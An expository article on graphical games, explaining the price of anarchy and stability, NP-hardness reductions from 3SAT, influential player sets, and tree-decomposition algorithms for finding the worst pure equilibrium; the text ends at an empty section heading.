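# Computing the price of anarchy and finding the most influential players in graphical games

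## Games on graphs and the two questions asked about them

In game theory, a game consists of players, a list of actions for each player, and a rule that turns everyone's choices into a payoff for each player. In a graphical game, the players are the nodes of a graph, and each player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours. Examples include salespeople who compete with colleagues in adjoining regions and machines that share load with the machines next to them. Salespeople at opposite ends of the country can still affect each other, but only through the people in between.

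Researchers ask two computational questions about these games. Players who each look after their own payoff may settle into an equilibrium, a stable pattern of actions, that is bad for the group, and the first question is how much total payoff the group can lose this way. A game often has many equilibria, and the second question is how to find a small set of players whose actions in a preferred equilibrium rule out all the others. Both questions concern the list of the game's equilibria, which can be far too long to write out.

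### What the graph saves

Kearns, Littman and Singh introduced graphical games in *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (2001) as a way to write down large games. In a general game, each player needs a payoff for every combination of all players' actions. With n players and α actions each, there are α^n combinations, so the game takes n·α^n numbers. In a graphical game, a player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours. If no player has more than Δ neighbours, each player's table covers at most α^(Δ+1) combinations, and the game takes about n·α^(Δ+1) numbers. For 100 players with two actions and three neighbours each, that is 1,600 numbers instead of roughly 10^32. Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg point out in *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* that the description grows only linearly with the number of players when Δ is constant.

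Representing a game on a graph doesn't change the underlying game theory. Any game can be represented this way on the complete graph, where all players are neighbours, though the saving then disappears. Kearns and colleagues compare the idea to Bayesian networks, which represent probability distributions compactly by recording only direct dependencies.

### Equilibria and what they cost

A joint action x assigns one action to every player, and u_i(x) is player i's payoff. An action is a best response for player i if no other action would give i a higher payoff when the other players' actions are fixed. A pure equilibrium is a joint action in which every player plays a best response. Ties are allowed, so a player may have another action that is equally good.

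Some games have no pure equilibrium. For example, if one player wants to match the other's choice and the second wants to differ, one of them always has a reason to switch. Nash's theorem guarantees only a mixed equilibrium, in which players may choose at random.

The welfare W(x) of a joint action is the sum of all the players' payoffs. Two ratios compare the equilibria with the best the group could do if somebody simply dictated the actions:

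price of anarchy = (highest welfare of any joint action) / (lowest welfare of any pure equilibrium)

price of stability = (highest welfare of any joint action) / (highest welfare of any pure equilibrium)

The idea of measuring a system by its worst equilibrium goes back to *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999). Earlier work had mostly compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, which assumes some coordination among the players. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted to know how much worse the outcome could be without any coordination, and they studied this in network traffic. Suppose two agents each have one unit of traffic to send over either of two identical links. If each picks a link by tossing a coin, neither can gain by doing something else, but half the time they pick the same link. The expected load on the busier link is therefore 3/2, compared with 1 if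 they take a link each. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou called the ratio of the worst equilibrium to the optimum the coordination ratio, and proved that with two identical links it never exceeds 3/2, however many agents there are. Papadimitriou coined the name "price of anarchy" shortly afterwards, according to *Price of Anarchy for Graph Coloring Games with Concave Payoff* (Kliemann, Shirazi Sheykhdarabadi and Srivastav, 2015).

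Loads are costs, so in that setting the ratio is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the optimal cost. Roughgarden (2015) keeps that order in the general definition in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*. With payoffs, the same order gives a number below 1. Kliemann and colleagues therefore divide the optimum by the worst equilibrium, so that 1 means no loss and a larger number means a larger loss. A ratio in the other order has to be inverted before the two can be compared.

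The price of stability suits a different situation, in which a designer can propose an outcome and the players only decide whether to stick to it. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, give an example in which the two ratios differ widely. In it, k players all need to get from the same source to the same destination, by either of two links. One link costs 1 in total and the other costs k, and the players on a link split its cost equally. If everyone is on the expensive link, each pays k/k = 1. A player who moved alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, so nobody has a reason to move, even though the group pays k times what it needs to. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to use the cheap link, and this outcome is optimal, so the price of anarchy is k and the price of stability is 1.

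### What "hard" means here

A problem is considered tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in the class. A co-NP-complete problem is one of the hardest among those in which every "no" has such a proof. A #P-complete problem is one of the hardest among those that ask how many short proofs of a "yes" there are.

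Deciding whether a game has a pure equilibrium is a typical NP problem. The equilibrium itself is a short proof that the answer is yes, and checking it means going through the players one at a time to see whether any could do better. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2011), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, proved the problem NP-complete, even for graphical games in which no player has more than three neighbours and the number of actions is fixed. A co-NP-complete example, from *Coordination Games on Graphs* (Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2015), is deciding whether a given joint action is one from which no group of up to k players could all gain by switching together. Any group that could is a short proof that the answer is no.

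Running time is measured against the length of the input. Gottlob and colleagues note that finding a pure equilibrium is easy when the game is given as one full table, since an algorithm can check every entry. The table is so large that even this exhaustive search takes polynomial time relative to its length. The 100-player game above is described by only 1,600 numbers, but the same search would have to go through 2^100 joint actions. Graphical games are therefore hard partly because their descriptions are so short.

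NP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P, the class of problems that have one, differs from NP. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that this was still unsettled in late November 2026, though most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. A few days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, the conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes that conjecture as a long-standing warm-up for P ≠ NP, but proving it does not settle whether P differs from NP.

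### Four players on a path

Four players are in a row, 1–2–3–4. Each chooses +1 or −1, gains 1 for every neighbour it matches and loses 1 for every neighbour it does not. We call these the signed payoffs.

In any pure equilibrium, player 1 must match its only neighbour, player 2, and player 4 must likewise match player 3. This leaves four candidates, ++++, ++−−, −−++ and −−−−, and all four are equilibria. In ++−−, player 2 matches player 1 and clashes with player 3, for a payoff of 0. If it switched, it would clash with player 1 and match player 3, again for a payoff of 0. The two split equilibria exist only because of such ties, and they would vanish if an equilibrium required every player to be strictly better off staying.

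Each link between neighbours counts twice in the welfare, once for each player. When all four players agree, the three matched links give a welfare of 6, the maximum over all joint actions. A split equilibrium has two matched links and one mismatched link, so its welfare is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. The price of anarchy is therefore 6/2 = 3, and the price of stability is 1.

Under zero-one payoffs, a match instead gives each player 1 and a mismatch gives 0. Apt and colleagues study this kind of game on general graphs, where the welfare is twice the number of matched links. The path has the same four equilibria as before. Full agreement still gives a welfare of 6, but a split now gives 4, so the price of anarchy falls to 6/4 = 1.5.

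The equilibria are the same under the zero-one and signed payoffs. A player with d neighbours who matches m of them earns m under the zero-one payoffs and m − (d − m) = 2m − d under the signed ones. Doubling a player's payoffs and subtracting a constant cannot change which of its own actions it prefers. More generally, Irfan and Ortiz (2018) state in *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks* that the equilibria stay the same if a player's payoff is multiplied by any positive number and any term that depends only on the other players' actions is added. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) uses the term "nonstrategic component" for the part of the payoffs that a player's own choice cannot affect. This component has no effect on the equilibria but can have a large effect on how efficient they look.

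Adding a constant to every player's payoff leaves the equilibria unchanged but can greatly change the price of anarchy. Under the signed payoffs, giving every player on the path 100 extra points regardless of what anyone plays lowers it from 3 to 406/402, or about 1.01. If each player instead loses half a point, the worst equilibrium has welfare 0 and the best has 4. Apt and colleagues set the ratio to infinity in such a case. If each player loses slightly more, the worst welfare is negative and the ratio is meaningless. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* shows that the payoffs of any game can even be rewritten so that the equilibria stay the same and every player earns zero in all of them. Trusting a price of anarchy therefore requires good reasons to believe the payoffs, including the parts that don't affect anyone's decisions.

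The gap between the two versions widens on longer paths. Under either kind of payoff, a joint action on a path of n players is an equilibrium exactly when it splits the path into blocks of at least two agreeing players, because a player alone in its block would match nobody and switch. The worst equilibrium has the most blocks, which for even n means n/2 pairs with alternating signs. This gives n/2 matched links and n/2 − 1 mismatched ones. The signed welfare is then 2 for any even n, against an optimum of 2(n − 1), so the price of anarchy is n − 1. The zero-one welfare is n, so the price of anarchy is 2(n − 1)/n = 2 − 2/n, which is always below 2.

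| Players on the path | Pure equilibria | Price of anarchy, signed | Price of anarchy, zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 68 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 8,362 | 19 | 1.9 |

Kliemann and colleagues give a bound showing that, for zero-one payoffs and two actions, the limit of 2 holds on every graph, not just on paths. The signed ratio changes much more abruptly. If a fifth player joins the four-player path, one block must have three members, so the worst welfare rises to 4 and the optimum to 8, and the price of anarchy falls from 3 to 2.

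The table also shows that the number of equilibria grows by a factor of about 1.6 with each extra player, even though the graph is about the simplest there is.

### Which players settle the outcome

Suppose that someone wants the four players to end up at the equilibrium ++++. Player 1 plays +1 in two equilibria, ++++ and ++−−, so player 1's action alone does not identify ++++. The actions of players 2 and 3 do, because ++++ is the only equilibrium in which both play +1. Irfan and Ortiz pose the influence question in this form. Given a desired equilibrium, they look for a set of players, usually the smallest, whose actions in that equilibrium are compatible with no other equilibrium.

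Irfan and Ortiz are motivated by policy with limited means, such as an attempt to reduce smoking by reaching only a few people in a social network. The players whose actions single out an equilibrium need not be central. In a small example network where everyone wants to side with the majority of their neighbours, fixing the actions of players 1, 2 and 3 leaves two possible equilibria, while fixing those of players 1 and 6, both at the fringes, leaves one. In the four-player path, the two ends, players 1 and 4, single out ++++ just as well as the middle pair does. Players 1 and 2 do not, because both also choose + in the equilibrium ++−−.

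The influential sets depend on the equilibria, not on the size of the payoffs. The signed and the zero-one path have the same equilibria and therefore the same influential sets, although one has twice the price of anarchy of the other.

Longer paths require larger sets. Suppose the number of players is even and the desired equilibrium has everyone playing +1. Pair the players as 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. Switching any one pair to −1 produces another equilibrium, so the set must contain at least one member of every pair, and therefore at least half the players. The even-numbered players are enough, because any block of −1s in an equilibrium is at least two players long and so includes one of them.

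## Why the worst pure equilibrium is hard to find

The worst equilibrium is easy to find on a path of players who want to match their neighbours. Most graphical games lack this simple structure, so an algorithm has to compute the welfare optimum and the worst equilibrium separately. It also has to check whether the game has a pure equilibrium, because without one there is no worst-equilibrium welfare to divide the optimum by.

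Deciding whether a graphical game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete. Finding the lowest welfare of any pure equilibrium is at least as hard, because an algorithm that finds it also determines whether an equilibrium exists. The decision version, whether a game has a pure equilibrium with welfare at most k, is also NP-complete. It is in NP because checking a proposed equilibrium and its welfare takes polynomial time. It is NP-hard because, when k is at least the sum of the players' highest payoffs, every pure equilibrium meets the bound, so the question becomes whether one exists.

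### Turning a formula into a game

The existence proof by Gottlob and colleagues starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause in a list true, where each clause has at most three variables, such as "X1 or not X2 or X5". It stays NP-complete if each variable occurs in at most three clauses.

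The game has one player for each variable and one for each clause. A variable and a clause are neighbours if the variable occurs in the clause, so no player has more than three neighbours. Every player can choose t (true), f (false) or a third action, u, which matters only when something has gone wrong. The table below lists the payoffs, and any choice not in it earns 1.

| Player | Neighbours' actions | Best response | Payoff |
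|---|---|---|---|
| Clause | all t or f, and they make the clause true | t | 3 |
| Clause | all t or f, and they make the clause false | u | 2 |
| Clause | at least one u | f | 2 |
| Variable | all t or f | t or f | 3 |
| Variable | at least one u | u | 2 |

If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the variable players can play it while all the clause players choose t. Everyone then earns 3, the highest payoff in the game, so this is an equilibrium.

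If the formula is unsatisfiable, the players keep switching strategies in a cycle. For example, the two clauses "X" and "not X" give a game with three players, X and one for each clause. If X plays t, the second clause is false and its player switches to u. X then switches to u because a neighbour is playing u. Both clause players respond with f, after which X prefers t or f again and the cycle repeats.

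The same reasoning works in general. If a variable played u in an equilibrium, all its clauses would play f, and the variable would then do better with t or f. So no variable plays u. No clause plays u either, because its variables would then have to play u. Every player therefore plays t or f. If a clause were false, its player would do better with u, so every clause must be true and its player must choose t. The pure equilibria therefore correspond one to one to the satisfying assignments.

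The same game shows that the welfare optimum is hard to compute. All N players earn 3 only at a satisfying assignment, so the highest welfare is 3N exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The problem is therefore NP-hard even for a planner who could dictate every action without regard to incentives.

Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, later proved NP-completeness under even tighter restrictions, with two actions per player and graphs of degree 3. Their game imitates a circuit of logic gates. The input players earn 1 whatever they do, and each gate player earns 1 for computing its gate correctly. Two further players observe the output. If it is true, both earn 1. If it is false, one earns 1 for matching the other's action and the other earns 1 for differing, so there is no pure equilibrium. Because all payoffs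 are 0 or 1, any player who can gain by switching actions gains a full point. The problem therefore stays NP-complete even if players tolerate missing out on any fixed amount below 1.

This result also exposes an error in work by Thomas and van Leeuwen, who published what they believed was a polynomial-time algorithm for every graphical game with two actions. Lampis and Lu (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*, point out that no such algorithm can exist unless P = NP.

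When a player can affect another who does not affect it, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is hard even if each player's payoff depends on at most two others. *The Influence of Neighbourhood and Choice* (Fischer, Holzer and Katzenbeisser, 2006) proves that this problem is NP-complete even with two actions and two possible payoffs per player. If each player's payoff depends on only one other player, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

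These proofs require complicated graphs, because there are fast algorithms for games on tree-like graphs with payoffs in tables. Gottlob and colleagues prove hardness for trees, but they describe the game differently. In their proof, one player watches all the variables and checks the whole formula, and a short program computes that player's payoff. A table of those payoffs would take exponential space.

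### Equilibria that must meet a condition

The problem remains hard even for games that obviously have a pure equilibrium. *Bounding the Uncertainty of Graphical Games* (Greco and Scarcello, 2012) studies equilibria that must satisfy a requirement, either on how likely a player is to choose some action or on the payoffs of some group of players. A requirement on payoffs can compare any easily computed function of them with a fixed number. Welfare is one such function, so the definition covers equilibria with welfare at most k.

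Greco and Scarcello's main construction again evaluates a formula. Variable players choose truth values, clause players report whether their clauses hold, and a binary tree of further players combines the reports. The player at the root, E, earns 2 if the whole formula is true and 1 if it is false. Greco and Scarcello state their results for mixed equilibria and add two helper players per variable to stop the variable players from randomising. The argument also works for pure equilibria, because every truth assignment extends to a pure equilibrium. Finding a pure equilibrium takes only a single pass up the tree, but deciding whether E earns 2 in any of them means deciding whether the formula is satisfiable. *On the complexity of constrained Nash equilibria in graphical games* (Greco and Scarcello, 2009) treats such requirements for both pure and mixed equilibria.

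Prescribing actions can have the same effect. *Constrained Pure Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (2016) studies games in which players earn a reward for each in-neighbour that makes the same choice, plus a fixed bonus for some choices. If the influence graph has no cycle, a pure equilibrium always exists, because the players can choose their actions one after another. But it is still NP-complete to decide whether there is an equilibrium in which a few given players take prescribed actions.

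We can also require an equilibrium to be Pareto or strong. A pure equilibrium is Pareto if no other pure equilibrium gives every player strictly more, and strong if no group of players could all gain by switching together. Gottlob and colleagues classified the complexity of both, and placed strong equilibria in Σ₂ᵖ, a class of questions of the form "is there a choice that no reply can defeat?" Most researchers believe that this class is strictly larger than NP.

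| Question about a graphical game | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does it have a pure equilibrium? | NP-complete |
| Does it have one in which a given player earns at least a given amount? | NP-complete |
| Does it have one with welfare at most k? | NP-complete |
| Does it have a Pareto equilibrium? | NP-complete |
| Is a given pure equilibrium Pareto? | co-NP-complete |
| Is a given pure equilibrium strong? | co-NP-complete |
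| Does it have a strong equilibrium? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A Pareto equilibrium exists whenever a pure equilibrium does, so deciding whether one exists is equally hard for both. But a Pareto equilibrium is harder to verify. It is easy to check that no player can gain by switching alone, but hard to check that no other equilibrium would be better for everyone. So after finding one equilibrium, we still know little about how it ranks among the others.

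### A price of anarchy that is either 1 or enormous

The price of anarchy is also hard to compute, even approximately. The results above don't quite settle this, because a ratio can be easier to compute than its two parts. The proof takes only a few lines once we know that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete. It does not appear to have been published for graphical games, so the full derivation follows.

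Start with any graphical game on a connected graph with n ≥ 2 players. Rescale each player's payoffs so that they lie between 1 and 2, which leaves the equilibria unchanged. Now give every player one extra action, "out", and pick a large number H. The new payoffs depend on whether a player has a neighbour who is out:

| Player's action | Some neighbour is out | No neighbour is out |
|---|---|---|
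| out | H | 0 |
| an old action | 0 | the old payoff, between 1 and 2 |

Suppose at least one player is out in some pure equilibrium. Each of that player's neighbours earns H by going out and 0 by doing anything else, so they must all be out. The same applies to their neighbours, and since the graph is connected, everyone is out. This is an equilibrium because every player has a neighbour who is out, so any player who switched would earn 0 instead of H.

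Now suppose that nobody is out. Each player earns at least 1 and would earn 0 by going out alone, so no player gains by switching to the new action. Switching between old actions gives the same payoffs as before. The joint action is therefore an equilibrium of the new game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the old one.

So the new game's pure equilibria are "everyone out" and the old game's pure equilibria. If H is at least 2, no player can earn more than H, so the optimum is nH, and "everyone out" reaches it. If the old game had no pure equilibrium, "everyone out" is the only one in the new game, and the price of anarchy is 1. If the old game had a pure equilibrium, that equilibrium's welfare in the new game is at most 2n, so the price of anarchy is at least nH/(2n) = H/2.

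With H = 2,000,000, the price of anarchy is at least a million if the old game had a pure equilibrium and 1 if it did not. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm always returned a number between the true price of anarchy and ρ times the true value. If we choose H larger than 2ρ, the algorithm would return at least H/2 when the old game had a pure equilibrium and at most ρ, which is less than H/2, when it did not. Comparing its output with H/2 would therefore solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Writing down H = 2^n takes only about n binary digits, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate even to within an exponentially large factor.

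Requiring the graph to be connected does not weaken the result. A game has a pure equilibrium exactly when each of its connected pieces has one, so the algorithm could run on each piece separately, and a player without neighbours always has a best action. The construction also needs neighbours to influence each other in both directions, or "out" might not spread to everyone. This holds in the games of Gottlob and colleagues and in the degree-3 version that Lampis and Lu cite. That version has two actions per player, and "out" adds a third, so the price of anarchy is impossible to approximate even when each player has three actions and at most three neighbours, and therefore a payoff table with at most 81 entries.

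In these games, the optimum and an equilibrium that attains it are both known in advance, so the price of stability is always 1. The only hard part is determining whether a much worse equilibrium also exists.

If every payoff in a game with a pure equilibrium lies between 1 and R, so does the price of anarchy. Always answering R therefore guarantees a factor of R without any computation, and polynomial-time algorithms can improve on this guarantee by at most a factor of 4 unless P = NP. To show this, we can replace each 0 in the construction's table with 1/2 and then double all the payoffs. They now run from 1 to R = 2H, and the price of anarchy is either 1 or at least R/4, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor better than R/4 for all such games unless P = NP.

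The most similar published proof is in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, which studies mixed equilibria of two-player games. There too, both players have a default action, and it is always an equilibrium for both to choose it. Any other equilibrium encodes a satisfying assignment and has higher welfare, so deciding whether an equilibrium better than the default exists is NP-hard.

Two results cover looser notions of equilibrium in games with compact descriptions. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the players follow a joint random plan, and none of them would gain by committing to a fixed action before seeing the plan's recommendation. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015) shows that finding such an equilibrium with higher welfare than the worst one is NP-hard. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) shows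 that computing the welfare guaranteed by the robust price of anarchy, a bound that also covers these looser equilibria, is NP-hard too.

These statements are about graphical games in general, and particular families can be far better behaved. For example, the limit is 2 for two-action matching games with zero-one payoffs.

### Hiding the best equilibrium instead

The price of stability is just as hard to approximate, and the proof only swaps the high and low payoffs:

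| Player's action | Some neighbour is out | No neighbour is out |
|---|---|---|
| out | 1 | 0 |
| an old action | 0 | H times the old payoff |

The pure equilibria are the same as before, since "out" is still the only best response for a player with a neighbour who is out, and still the worst choice for any other player. But "everyone out" now has a welfare of only n, while the optimum and every joint action in which nobody is out have a welfare between nH and 2nH.

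If the old game had no pure equilibrium, the only equilibrium welfare is n, and the price of stability is at least H. If it had one, the best equilibrium has a welfare of at least nH, so the price of stability is at most 2. A large ratio now means that the old game had no pure equilibrium, whereas in the first construction it meant that there was one. The price of anarchy is now easy to estimate, because "everyone out" is always the worst equilibrium and the ratio is therefore between H and 2H for any old game.

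A designer who can propose an outcome is therefore not much better off than one who must plan for the worst equilibrium. The designer may know that very high welfare is possible but have no efficient way to find out whether any equilibrium comes close to it.

### Many actions and few neighbours

Another way to look for easier problems is to require less of the players than a best response. *Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) requires only that no player choose its worst response, meaning an action that does strictly worse than every alternative. With two actions per player, this is the same as requiring best responses, but with 28 it is a very weak requirement. Even so, when circuits compute the payoffs, deciding whether such a joint action exists is NP-complete for every fixed number of actions from two upwards.

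In graphical games where the players have many actions and few neighbours, deciding whether there is a pure equilibrium can be harder than deciding whether all players can avoid their worst responses at once. Ahunbay and colleagues consider games in which every player has m actions and at most Δ neighbours, with m ≥ e(Δ² + 1), where e ≈ 2.718. In all of these games, some joint action lets every player avoid its worst response. But deciding whether there is a pure equilibrium takes polynomial time if m is at most 27 and is NP-complete if m is 28 or more.

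The condition on m comes from a probability argument. Suppose every player picks one of its m actions uniformly at random. Whatever the others do, a player has at most one strictly worst action, so it picks that action with probability at most 1/m. Whether it does so depends only on its own choice and its neighbours' choices. Players at least three steps apart share no neighbours, so these events are independent for them. At most Δ² other players are closer than that. The Lovász Local Lemma then guarantees a positive probability that no player picks its strictly worst action, provided that e · (1/m) · (Δ² + 1) ≤ 1, or equivalently m ≥ e(Δ² + 1).

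For Δ = 2 the condition requires at least 14 actions, since 5e ≈ 13.6, and for Δ = 3 it requires at least 28, since 10e ≈ 27.2. With 27 actions or fewer, no player in these games can have more than two neighbours, so the graph consists only of paths, cycles and isolated players. An algorithm can go along a path storing only the actions of the last two players. Adding the next player's action is then enough to check whether the player just before is playing a best response. Even with 27 actions there are only 729 pairs to store. On a cycle, the algorithm also tries every combination of actions for the first two players.

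When each player has at least 28 actions, the condition allows three neighbours, which is enough to cover the hard games of Gottlob and colleagues. Those games have only three actions per player, but copying actions raises the number to 28. A copy has the same payoffs as the original and the same effect on everyone else, so adding it can't create an equilibrium in a game that had none or destroy an existing one.

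The jump at 28 actions therefore comes from a change in which graphs the condition on m allows, not from 28 actions being harder to handle than 27. Without that condition, two actions are already enough for NP-completeness when players have three neighbours.

The price of anarchy has the same threshold in this class. On paths and cycles, the algorithm can record the lowest and highest welfare so far for each pair of actions, which gives the exact ratio whenever an equilibrium exists. For any m ≥ 28, one can take a hard game with two actions and three neighbours, add the action "out", and copy actions until each player has m. Copying does not change any welfare value, so the price of anarchy is still either 1 or at least H/2.

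## Exact computation on tree-like graphs

The hard games of the previous section have graphs with many interlocking cycles. If the graph is a tree and the payoffs are given in tables, a single pass over the players finds the worst equilibrium exactly. The same method works on other graphs, but its running time grows exponentially with the graph's treewidth.

### One pass up a tree

Any player can be chosen as the root. Every other player then has one parent, which is its neighbour on the path to the root, and may have children. A player's subtree consists of the player and everyone below it. Once we fix the actions of a player v and its parent, the payoffs of players in v's subtree don't depend on anyone else outside it, so an algorithm can handle the subtree separately.

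Let L_v(a, b) be the lowest total payoff in v's subtree when v plays a, its parent plays b, and everyone in the subtree plays a best response. If that is impossible, L_v(a, b) = ∞. For a player with children c_1, …, c_d,

L_v(a, b) = min [ u_v(a, b, a_1, …, a_d) + L_{c_1}(a_1, a) + … + L_{c_d}(a_d, a) ],

where the minimum is over all children's actions a_1, …, a_d that make a a best response for v. A leaf has no children, so its entry is its own payoff if a is a best response to b, and ∞ otherwise. The root has no parent, so b drops out. Its lowest entry is the welfare of the worst pure equilibrium, or ∞ if the game has none.

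In the four-player path with signed payoffs, rooted at player 4, player 1 is a leaf and must match player 2, which earns it 1. Player 2 therefore always has one match. If it also matches player 3, it earns 2 and the subtree total is 2 + 1 = 3. If it clashes with player 3, it earns 0 and the total is 0 + 1 = 1. Clashing is still a best response because switching would also earn player 2 0.

If player 3 matches player 4, player 2 can either match player 3, for a total of 2 + 3 = 5, or clash with it, for a total of 0 + 1 = 1. If player 3 clashes with player 4, it has to match player 2, and the total is 0 + 3 = 3. The table also includes the highest totals, which come from the same recurrence with max in place of min and −∞ in place of ∞.

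| Player | Lowest, same action as parent | Lowest, different action | Highest, same action as parent | Highest, different action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ∞ | 1 | −∞ |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Player 4 must match player 3 and earns 1. The worst equilibrium welfare is therefore 1 + 1 = 2, and the best is 1 + 5 = 6. Tracing the choice behind each minimum back down the tree gives a worst equilibrium, −−++ or its mirror image.

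To find the optimum, we drop the best-response condition and maximise. In the last two columns, only player 1's −∞ changes. It becomes −1 because player 1 may now clash with player 2. The optimum is again 6, so the price of anarchy is again 3.

The algorithm reads each entry of each payoff table once and adds up at most Δ + 1 numbers per entry. Computing the price of anarchy on a tree therefore takes little longer than reading the payoff tables.

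*A Distributed Algorithm for Optimising over Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria* (Chapman, Farinelli and colleagues, 2010) gives a version in which the players compute these tables themselves and send them to their neighbours. The algorithm looks for the best equilibrium and assigns a value of −∞ to any action that is not a best response. It relies on the rule max(x + y, x + z) = x + max(y, z), which lets a player pass on only the best total for each case instead of a full list. The same rule holds for min. Similar rules hold for some other criteria, so the algorithm can also rank equilibria by the payoff of the worst-off player or by the product of all payoffs.

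On graphs with cycles, Chapman and colleagues let the players keep exchanging tables until the values settle. This no longer guarantees the best equilibrium, but in their tests it found the best one more than 82% of the time and was otherwise within 2% of it on average. A similar method for the worst equilibrium could only underestimate the price of anarchy, because any equilibrium it found would have at least the welfare of the worst one.

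### Bags of players

Checking whether a player's action is a best response requires knowing the actions of the player and all its neighbours at the same time. On a general graph, we therefore first link any two players who belong to the same neighbourhood, where each player's neighbourhood includes the player itself. If influence runs both ways along every link, this links every pair of players at most two steps apart. We call the result the joined graph.

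The next step is a tree decomposition of the joined graph. This is a tree whose nodes are sets of players, called bags, with three properties:

- Every player is in at least one bag.
- Any two linked players are together in at least one bag.
- The bags that contain a given player form a connected part of the tree.

The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of a graph is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. Subtracting one gives trees a treewidth of 1, since bags of two are enough for them. If a group of players are all linked to each other, some bag contains the whole group. In the joined graph, every player's neighbourhood is such a group, so we can attach each player's payoff and best-response condition to one bag that contains its neighbourhood.

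The recurrence now runs over bags. For a bag B and a joint action x of its players,

F_B(x) = (payoffs attached to B) + Σ_C min F_C(y).

The sum is over B's child bags C, and each minimum is over the joint actions y of C that agree with x on the players the two bags share. If a player attached to B is not playing a best response, F_B(x) = ∞. Each payoff is counted once because it is attached to only one bag.

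Two bags are enough for the four-player path: {1, 2, 3}, with players 1 and 2 attached, and {2, 3, 4}, with players 3 and 4 attached. The first bag passes on a total of 3 if players 2 and 3 match and 1 if they don't. In the second bag, player 4 matches player 3 and earns 1, while player 3 earns 2 if it matches player 2 and 0 if it doesn't. The equilibrium totals are 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 and 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, as before.

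If the joined graph has a decomposition of width w, each bag has at most α^(w+1) joint actions. A cycle has treewidth 2, but its joined graph needs bags of up to five players, made up of the first two players on the cycle and three consecutive others. Ahunbay and colleagues' method for cycles is another form of this algorithm.

### Constraints and probabilities

Researchers developed these algorithms in two ways, originally to decide whether a pure equilibrium exists. Gottlob and colleagues treat the game as a constraint satisfaction problem, where the task is to assign values to variables so that every constraint holds. Each player's constraint allows only the joint actions of its neighbourhood in which that player gives a best response, so the solutions are exactly the pure equilibria.

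If the neighbourhoods can be arranged in a suitable tree, the algorithm goes up the tree and deletes every entry that has no match left in at least one of the lists directly below it. If the list at the root ends up empty, there is no equilibrium. Otherwise, a second pass down the tree deletes every entry that has no match left in the list directly above it, and each entry that remains belongs to some equilibrium. The algorithm can then write out all the equilibria without backtracking, although there may be exponentially many.

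Gottlob and colleagues measure a bag by the number of neighbourhoods needed to cover it, rather than the number of players in it. This measure, hypertree width, is at most the treewidth of the original graph plus one. If k neighbourhoods cover a bag, its number of joint actions is at most the product of the sizes of those neighbourhoods' payoff tables. Bounded treewidth therefore gives a polynomial-time algorithm even if some players have many neighbours, because those players' tables already make the input long. If all players are neighbours of each other, the treewidth is n − 1, but a single neighbourhood covers all the players, so the algorithm just searches one full table.

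A Pareto equilibrium is also easy to find on trees. Gottlob and colleagues pick an equilibrium that gives the root player its highest equilibrium payoff, so no other equilibrium can be strictly better for everyone. This equilibrium can still have low welfare because it is chosen based on the root player's payoff.

On trees, checking whether a given equilibrium is strong takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is NP-complete, even on binary trees. In the proof, each leaf represents a clause of a formula and picks a literal (a variable or its negation) that would make the clause true. If two leaves pick contradictory literals, the players on the path between them can form a coalition from which they all gain. The strong equilibria are therefore those whose literals are consistent, and these correspond to satisfying assignments.

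*Computing Pure Nash Equilibria via Markov Random Fields* (Daskalakis, 2018; first published with Papadimitriou in 2006) turns the game into a Markov random field, a probability distribution whose probabilities are products of factors that each involve only a few variables. Each player contributes a factor of 1 if it plays a best response and a small number ε otherwise. A joint action in which k players are not playing a best response has weight ε^k, so its weight is 1 exactly when it is a pure equilibrium. Finding the most likely joint action is a standard problem in statistics, and the junction tree algorithm solves it by passing tables between the bags of a tree decomposition.

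To include welfare, we can set player i's factor to e^(−u_i) if their action is a best response and to 0 otherwise. An equilibrium then has weight e^(−W), so the most likely joint action is the worst equilibrium. Taking logarithms turns the products into the sums of the previous recurrence.

The translation also makes other statistical methods available, such as simulated annealing, though these come without guarantees. Daskalakis found a new class of tractable games, in which the numbers of actions and neighbours are bounded and the treewidth grows at most in proportion to log n. These games are tractable because a constant raised to a multiple of log n is a power of n. The algorithm needs only a decomposition whose width is within a constant factor of the minimum. Fast algorithms can find one, although finding the best decomposition is NP-hard.

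### Which graphs are easy

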